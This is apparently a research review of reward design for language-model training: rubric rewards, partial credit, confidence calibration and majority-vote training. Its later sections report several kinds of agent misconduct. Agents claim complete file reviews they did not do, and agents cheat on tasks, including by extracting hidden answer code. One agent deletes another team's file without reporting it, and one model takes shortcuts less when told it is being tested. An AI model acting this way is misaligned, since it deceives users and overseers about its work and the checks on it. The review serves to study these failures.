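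Two judges also compared answers from the trained and untrained models without seeing a rubric or knowing which model wrote each answer. The table shows how often they chose the model trained with the weighted sum, excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts. Appropriateness is the average over four criteria that apply in every domain, such as answering the main request first and leaving out material that doesn't help.

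| Domain | Change in appropriateness | DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the trained model | GPT-5.6-luna chose the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | 34% | 6% |
| Science | −11.2 | 99% | 10% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | 76% | 55% |
| Writing | +16.0 | 100% | 99% |

In writing tasks, all the evidence favors the trained model, though the researchers can't fully explain why. In dialogue, both judges preferred the trained model, though GPT-5.6-luna did so only slightly. The trained model's dialogue responses were less appropriate, mostly because they included repetition and unnecessary material.

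On science, the judges disagree about whether completeness is worth the extra length. Among the answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred, at most 1% of the trained model's met the criterion against unnecessary material, compared with 35–42% for the untrained model. The science rubrics required substantive work, such as deriving a threshold energy, so just naming an item usually earned nothing. To raise its reward, the model had to write more real content, and it wrote more than readers needed.

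### Lenient judges, missing criteria and fixed rubrics

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had already found in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that rubric scores could rise while answers got worse. They attributed this to overly lenient judges and incomplete rubrics.

To separate these causes, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either a weak or a strong judge. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on about 92% of both. At each checkpoint, the researchers measured what share of the criteria newly accepted by the training judge were rejected by the whole panel. In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge and stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. A typical error was to accept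 a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one.

A stronger judge reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

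Mahmoud and colleagues connect this to what the rubrics reward. About 90% of the weight went to including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% to being correct or avoiding a fault. Listing what an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. The researchers call this evidence correlational, because they didn't train a model on rubrics with a different balance. They also did only one training run for each setting.

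Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) suspect in *Rubric Dropout* that the trouble comes partly from rewarding the same criteria at every training step. A model that opens every answer with a tidy summary can satisfy "well-organized" on thousands of prompts. They therefore leave out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step, but score all answers to the same prompt on the same criteria so that the scores remain comparable.

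GPT-4o-mini graded Qwen3-8B during training, and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded it in testing. The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Training rubric | HealthBench-Hard, best | HealthBench-Hard, late | ResearchQA, best | ResearchQA, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% left out | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% left out | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

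The models reached similar peaks, so leaving out criteria mainly slowed the later decline without stopping it. On ResearchQA, the score with half the criteria left out still fell by about 16 points between its peak and step 600. The advantage over the full rubric persisted when the researchers extended training to two full passes through the data.

Randomly omitting criteria from a weighted sum doesn't correct how much each one counts on average. Suppose each training step uses three of the five criteria in the fever example. An answer that earns only the four easy points scores 2/3 when the critical criterion is included and 1 when it isn't, which averages 0.8, the same as when all five are used. Yang and colleagues prove a similar result in general and suggest, as an intuition rather than an established mechanism, that omission works by making the reward for any one criterion less reliable.

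### Evidence that separates the diagnoses

The sharpest disagreement is over whether the rubric's criteria or the adding up of their scores is at fault. Mahmoud and colleagues used weighted sums in all their main runs, so we can't tell from their results how much the summing contributed. The later medical experiment kept the wording of every criterion and changed only how the criteria were grouped, which recovered 8.9 of the 28 points lost in appropriateness. This is direct evidence that incomplete rubrics are not the whole explanation.

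But the same researchers also found evidence that missing criteria are a problem. They kept the weighted sum and added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user. This raised appropriateness by 8.2 points, almost as much as grouping did. Adding the criterion to ProRubric brought appropriateness to 43.1, higher than either change alone. Some of the gain is unsurprising, because the added criterion closely resembles what the consensus criteria measure. Even so, the two faults appear to be largely separate.

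The success of the single overall score fits both explanations, because it avoids adding up small items and also lets the judge penalize faults that no criterion covers. When the researchers inserted an unnecessary high-risk test into an answer, the overall score fell by 4.5 points, although nothing in the rubric forbade the test. ProRubric's failure clauses also add conditions that the original rubric lacked, and removing most of them lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points.

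The evidence on lenient judges doesn't conflict with either explanation. The medical experiment changed the judge that scored the tests, but its training rewards always came from the same small model, Doubao-mini, so it didn't test whether a stronger training judge would have helped. For Mahmoud and colleagues, a stronger training judge roughly halved the decline in overall quality. There were signs that leniency mattered in the medical experiment too, as a judge from Doubao-mini's family accepted consensus criteria that DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected in 27.5% of cases before training and in about 45% afterwards.

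Both sets of experiments that changed the weights within a sum found no benefit. Tripling the weight of the critical criteria did not improve medical appropriateness. Yang and colleagues gave more weight to the criteria on which a model's answers differed most, and this lowered the late HealthBench-Hard score from 28.2 to 27.0. They suspect that the change put more pressure on the criteria the model was learning to game.

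## Whether partial credit inflates a model's view of its own success

The experiments on code, reasoning steps and rubrics measured what models did but rarely measured what the models reported about their own performance. No published study appears to have trained one copy of a model with partial credit and another with a binary reward, then compared how accurately each judges its own success. The available evidence consists of predictions based on how rewards are calculated, training experiments with other aims, and measurements of overconfident agents whose training outsiders can't inspect.

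The closest experiment is in *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation* (2026). Its agents received one reward from the environment, a second based on their own judgment of their actions, and a third, the calibration reward, for making those judgments agree with the real completion rate. The second is a kind of partial credit that the agents give themselves. Without the calibration reward, the agents became overconfident about their choice of actions. But both versions of the training included the self-awarded credit, so the experiment shows the effect of the calibration reward and doesn't test replacing partial credit with a binary reward. The researchers attribute the overconfidence to a bias in the agents' self-judgments, which unit tests wouldn't share.

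### What the arithmetic predicts

The predictions in this part are derivations that no experiment has tested. Suppose a designer adds a confidence term to a pass-rate reward, and scores the stated confidence q against the pass rate s instead of against full success. The average penalty is then:

```
average of (q − s)²  =  (q − average s)²  +  variance of s
```

The variance doesn't depend on q, so the model does best by reporting its average pass rate. If it passes 80% of the tests in 95% of its attempts and every test in the other 5%, that average is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.81. The best report is therefore 81%, although the model succeeds only 5% of the time.

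As an estimate of the pass rate, 81% is perfectly calibrated. The trouble comes when a user reads it as the chance that the program works. The size of the resulting error is:

```
best report − chance of full success
    = chance of failure × average score of failed attempts
```

In the example, the error is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. The error is never negative, so scoring confidence against partial credit can only raise the report, and more generous credit raises it further. If each failed attempt earned 0.2 instead of 0.8, the best report would be 24%.

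The confidence term can also change which strategy the model prefers. Suppose a safe strategy always passes 80% of the tests, while a bold one passes all of them 85% of the time and none the other 15%. The table shows the confidence that maximizes each reward on average, and the resulting average reward.

| Reward | Safe: best report | Safe: reward | Bold: best report | Bold: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
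| Pass rate alone | Any | 0.80 | Any | 0.85 |
| Pass rate, confidence scored against pass rate | 80% | 0.80 | 85% | 0.72 |
| Pass rate, confidence scored against full success | 0% | 0.80 | 85% | 0.72 |
| Full success, confidence scored against full success | 0% | 0.00 | 85% | 0.72 |

Rewarding the pass rate alone favors the bold strategy. Adding the squared penalty favors the safe one, because the penalty is largest when the outcome is uncertain, and the safe strategy predictably fails in the same way every time. The bold strategy would now need about an 89% chance of full success to earn more. Scoring confidence against full success corrects the safe strategy's report from 80% to 0%, but the model still earns more by failing reliably. The designer could remove that preference by making the main reward binary, as in the last row (RLCR), or, in this example, by multiplying the penalty by less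 than about 0.39.

Some evidence suggests that scoring a model's reported confidence against real outcomes corrects it. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Before training, the agent's average confidence was 47.5%, but its success rate was 5.7% per step. Four versions of a calibration reward lowered its confidence to between 8% and 16%, and it still completed about a fifth of the tasks.

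Much of that improvement came from learning that success is rare, which doesn't help tell good steps from bad. But the agent also ranked its steps better. Among the 10% of early steps in which it was most confident, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. An agent trained only to write its confidence in the right format did not improve.

### When confidence isn't part of the reward

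Most of the partial-credit schemes in the earlier experiments score only the work. Like the correctness-only reward that Tan and colleagues tested, they don't penalize overstated confidence, so they can affect self-assessment only indirectly, through the statements that accompany rewarded work.

In the first bookings example, the do-nothing program had an advantage of +0.20 under the pass-rate reward and −0.25 under the binary reward. Any statement at the end of the program gets the same advantage, so if the statement is "this handles all cases", the pass-rate reward reinforces a false claim that the binary reward would discourage.

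But if the model had written that overlapping bookings remain unmerged, partial credit would reinforce an honest admission. A binary reward never does this, because honest admissions of failure occur only in failed attempts, which never get a positive advantage under that reward. Claims of success do get a positive advantage whenever they accompany one of the group's successes. The binary reward therefore gives a model some incentive to stop admitting failure, even if it also discourages individual false claims.

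Partial credit reinforces whatever the model tends to write about its failed attempts that score higher, so the arithmetic doesn't determine whether overclaiming rises or falls. It should increase overclaiming in a model that usually claims success, but it might preserve candour in a candid model. The effect also depends on whether the model learns to link its claims to features of the code or just makes the same claim more often regardless of the code.

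### Judges that prefer confident answers

A judge can also reward confidence directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new answers. Its scores fall on a scale, so a wrong answer can earn more than the minimum.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward scores depend on stated confidence. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test of reward models, in which one answer is known to be better, and added a random confidence score that was either high (7 to 10 out of 10) or low (0 to 3). ArmoRM is a reward model, while Tulu-2-DPO is a chat model whose probabilities can serve as scores. The percentages exclude ties.

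| Comparison | ArmoRM | Tulu-2-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer with itself: chose the high-confidence copy | 97% | 60% |
| Worse answer with itself: chose the high-confidence copy | 87% | 59% |
| No confidence stated: chose the worse answer | 8% | 25% |
| Worse answer confident, better one unconfident: chose the worse answer | 59% | 36% |

When neither answer stated a confidence, ArmoRM almost always scored the better one higher. Adding a confidence score unrelated to quality made it score the worse answer higher more often than the better one. This bias was much weaker in Tulu-2-DPO, so its size varies a lot between models.

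Leng and colleagues also compared two public models trained with human preferences to earlier versions without that training. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the earlier versions gave a wide range of confidence figures, while the later ones mostly gave figures near the top of the scale. This fits the idea that training passed on the judges' preference, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of that preference from the effects of everything else that changed.

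They tried two remedies. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. For a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, this cut calibration error on grade-school maths problems by 6.4 points compared with standard training, and raised accuracy by 2.7 points. The other scores the answer with its confidence figure removed, then adjusts the result:

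```
reward = answer score
         + 2 × (answer score − recent average) × (confidence − 0.5)
```

If an answer scores 1 point below the recent average, stating 90% confidence lowers its reward by another 0.8 points, while stating 10% raises it by 0.8. This penalizes confident failure but doesn't reward accurate probabilities. Because the adjustment changes linearly with stated confidence, a model gets the most reward by stating 100% when its expected score is above average and 0% otherwise. The adjustment still lowered calibration error in the team's tests, perhaps because training stopped long before the model reached those extremes.

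These experiments are the best evidence that a graded reward can inflate stated confidence, but they don't show that grading is the cause. A judge that only marked answers right or wrong could also favor a confident tone, while a pass rate has no such bias because the tests don't measure tone.

Judges can overrate work even when it contains no statement of confidence. Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge overrated answers to hard maths problems by 11 points on average. It did so even though they had calibrated it on 1,024 labelled answers from other models, and its average calibration error was only 0.074 during training on a broader set of problems. If a developer used the judge's estimates for the hard problems as targets for stated confidence, a model that matched them perfectly would also overstate its success by 11 points on average.

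### Rewarding a model for being sure

Some training methods deliberately reward confidence. They reward an answer either for the model's certainty in it, calculated from token probabilities, or for matching the majority of the model's other answers, so they need no answer key. The hope is that the answers a model is surest about are usually right.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show what majority voting does to a model's probabilities. Each round of training rewards the most common answer and penalizes movement away from the current policy, with a strength β. If the model reached the best policy for that round, the odds of the majority answer would be multiplied as follows:

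```
new odds of the majority answer = old odds × e^(1/β)
```

With β = 1, the probability of an answer that starts at 40% would rise to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. A real update moves only part of the way, but in the same direction whether or not the answer is right. He and colleagues prove that if the majority answer stays the same and training keeps making it more likely, its probability approaches 100%.

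One experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems. At first, rewarding the majority answer worked at least as well as using an answer key. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy on separate tests fell. Changing the training settings only delayed the decline, and the model collapsed after around 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings.

Rewards based on token probabilities failed in other ways. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens favors short outputs, so the model's answers became too short. Averaging a measure of uncertainty over the tokens favors predictable text, so the model repeated itself.

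When He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, its usual answer changed from wrong to right on two and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred. Training on problems the model got wrong did sometimes correct its answers to unrelated problems. The team also found that training on small datasets could avoid the collapse.

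In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) investigated why training on majority answers collapses. They trained three Qwen3 models with correct answers, with majority answers, and with majority answers after removing the wrong ones. Majority answers led to early gains and then a rapid decline. Removing the wrong ones stabilized training, so the collapse came mainly from the model reinforcing its own mistakes. In a practical version, the researchers obtained correct answers for only 20% of the problems, which a small network selected by predicting where the majority was wrong. This consistently beat majority voting alone.

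These experiments show that training can raise a model's certainty while its accuracy falls. But certainty here means token probabilities and agreement between answers, and the models might not have stated higher confidence if asked. The majority-vote reward is also either 1 or 0, so it gives no partial credit. Its flaw is that it rewards answers for matching the model's most common answer without checking whether that answer is correct, and a reward can have this flaw with or without partial credit.

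### The dispute over misleading answers

Wen and colleagues argued in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a 2025 conference paper, that ordinary training on human feedback can make models more convincing without making them more correct. Their experiments covered programming problems and questions about long stories. The result, if it holds, concerns how people assess a model's work, which is related to but different from how the model assesses its own.

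*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a 2026 re-examination in ICLR Blogposts, found serious faults in the story experiment. The training code cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, without the story. Under these conditions, a model could learn to argue persuasively but not to answer correctly. In the repeat runs, each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

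The re-examiners then repeated one version of the experiment with full stories, a newer model (Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 2) and written reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose along with the reward during training, from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%.

They attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing information, but their results are less clear. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the hacking did not return. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little, while the newer model or the written reasoning may explain why it stopped gaming the reward. They did not separate these two changes, repeat the tests with human judges, or rerun the version with a purpose-built reward model. The original team told them it had limited the information deliberately,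 to reflect the conditions in which people really evaluate answers.

The programming half of the study is closer to partial credit, because the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests for each problem, so a program could earn it without solving the problem. The re-examiners found faults here too. The study's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard for people to check. But they did not rerun the training, so it is unknown whether credit for easy tests, the length limits or something else made the programs misleading.

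### How far agents overestimate their success

Agents provide more direct evidence of inflated self-assessment, though not of its cause. Besides the reviews of finished patches, Kaddour and colleagues collected estimates partway through their 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The reviewing model could read the work so far but couldn't run the tests.

| Model | Actual success | Estimate a quarter of the way in | Three quarters of the way in | After the patch |
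|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 17% | 61% |

The model's confidence fell as it worked, by about as much on successful attempts as on failed ones. Its confidence then jumped when it saw a finished patch. Claude Opus 4.5 went from underestimating its success by 10 points to overestimating it by 34.

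A plausible patch seems to distract the reviewer from how hard the task is. In a task involving a dark-mode setting in the qutebrowser web browser, the model estimated a 45% chance of success before any work began, because it might not find the exact name of a setting. After seeing a reasonable-looking patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs instead of checking correctness reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points. In a task from the OpenLibrary project, an ordinary review gave a one-line patch an 85% chance of working, but the patch failed. The bug-finding review found that a later function would still omit the new field, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

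The improvement is less impressive on average than in this example. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the new instructions lowered estimates by 12 points on failed patches and 11 on successful ones, so the reviewer became more pessimistic but no better at telling failures from successes. A simple statistical correction to the original estimates gave much better calibration. For Claude Opus 4.5, estimates fell by 16 points on failures and 8 on successes, which suggests that the review found real faults, but the sample was too small to be sure.

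Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before starting work. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most could still tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. Larger and newer models weren't generally better at this, although the Claude models showed some improvement.

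In a second experiment, each model could accept or decline nine programming contracts in a row, earning $1 for a success and losing $1 for a failure. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could solve about half of them. The models' decisions made sense given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and came to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates and roughly broke even.

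The two studies differ on how confidence changes during a long task. Barkan and colleagues asked agents to estimate their success after every tool call on SWE-bench Verified, and the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. Kaddour and colleagues saw confidence fall in 97% of Claude Opus 4.5's attempts. The models, tasks and methods all differed. Barkan's team asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour's team asked a separate reviewer instructed to look for signs of confusion. Overconfidence measured this way depends partly on who makes the estimate and how researchers ask for it.

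### Reports of work the agent didn't do

OverclaimBench, the set of file-review tasks by Smyth and colleagues, avoids that difficulty by comparing an agent's final report with its log. The agent skipped at least one file in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those it misled the user, either by claiming a complete review or by not mentioning the skipped files. The table breaks down the incomplete runs for some of the twelve models.

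| Model | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Grok-4.6 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 10% | 56% | 34% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18% | 9% | 74% |
| All twelve models | 20% | 28% | 53% |

Grok-4.6 rarely claimed that its review was complete, but three quarters of its incomplete reports would still give a user the wrong impression by leaving out gaps.

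The test leniently credits an agent with reading a whole file if a single line unique to that file appears in its tool results. Only 19.3% of runs covered every line. All the files for each task fit within the models' context windows, so the agents could have read everything.

Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files and checked whether the agents' reports mentioned them. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, while those that had opened every file missed 32%. Agents that admitted gaps missed even more (77%), but their users, unlike those given false reports, had a warning.

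Doing more of the work didn't make the reports more honest. In a further 1,200 runs with six models, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents, which are additional agents that take on parts of the job. Requiring them led to more complete reviews, but among the reviews that remained incomplete, at least 83% of each model's reports did not disclose the gap.

These rates come from demanding tasks and could be much lower in everyday use. The researchers chose large collections of files after finding that simpler ones didn't reliably produce overclaiming. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have affected its results.

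### Less cheating, but similar claims

The newest models cheat less often on some tests. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1, 2026. The tracker includes a reward-hacking benchmark that measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released in November, cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and that OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates.

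That is a notable improvement for OpenAI. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, detected a higher cheating rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The two organizations used different tasks, so their figures can't be compared to measure the size of the improvement.

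Cheating and overclaiming overlap, but one can change without the other. Faisal describes a Gray Swan scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. That agent both cheated and concealed a problem, but an agent can also follow every rule and then exaggerate what it achieved.

A low cheating rate may also mean that the model recognised it was being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark on agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

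In some runs of the wider benchmark, Fable 5.2 also misreported the numbers its code used. The researcher's impression was that it lied and overclaimed about as much as Opus 5.5, although it took obvious shortcuts about a third as often. The work took a few days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it is a reason not to treat the lower cheating rates as evidence of better self-assessment.

### Why these gaps can't be pinned on partial credit

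Developers of the leading models don't publish the rewards they train with, and reports on open models describe the rewards only in outline. We can't tell which of the agents in these tests received partial credit, or how much. Even if we could, comparing their overconfidence wouldn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the models also differ in size, data and other training.

Damani and colleagues found that binary rewards also produce overconfidence, so we might see a large gap between stated and actual success with or without partial credit.

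Part of the gap may come from poor reviewing skills rather than anything a model learned about itself from rewards. Kaddour and colleagues had models review each other's patches as well as their own. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than those from other developers' models, but Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. The reviewers were overconfident in every combination, and a model that is too lenient with everyone's code will also overrate its own.

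Smyth and colleagues suspect that training leads models to claim work they haven't done. Graders may reward a convincing report because they can't see whether the work happened, so an honest admission could score lower than a false claim. The researchers also suggest that the training tasks may have been so easy that models nearly always did the work they reported, in which case training could not have taught them the difference between finishing and claiming to have finished. Neither explanation requires partial credit, and the researchers did not test either one.

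The most direct account from a developer comes from OpenAI, which, according to Smyth and colleagues, attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that only looked successful. Such a grader rewards failed work by mistake, and it could make the same mistake if it gave only full credit or none.

OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench came after that change, yet 93.6% of their incomplete reports were misleading. The training may have helped on impossible tasks without carrying over to tasks that are long but possible. It may also have prevented worse results, but there is no version of the same models without the training to compare against.

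OpenAI reports further changes for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, including to its grading during reinforcement learning. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also changed the model's earlier training data, so the improvement can't be credited to the grading alone.
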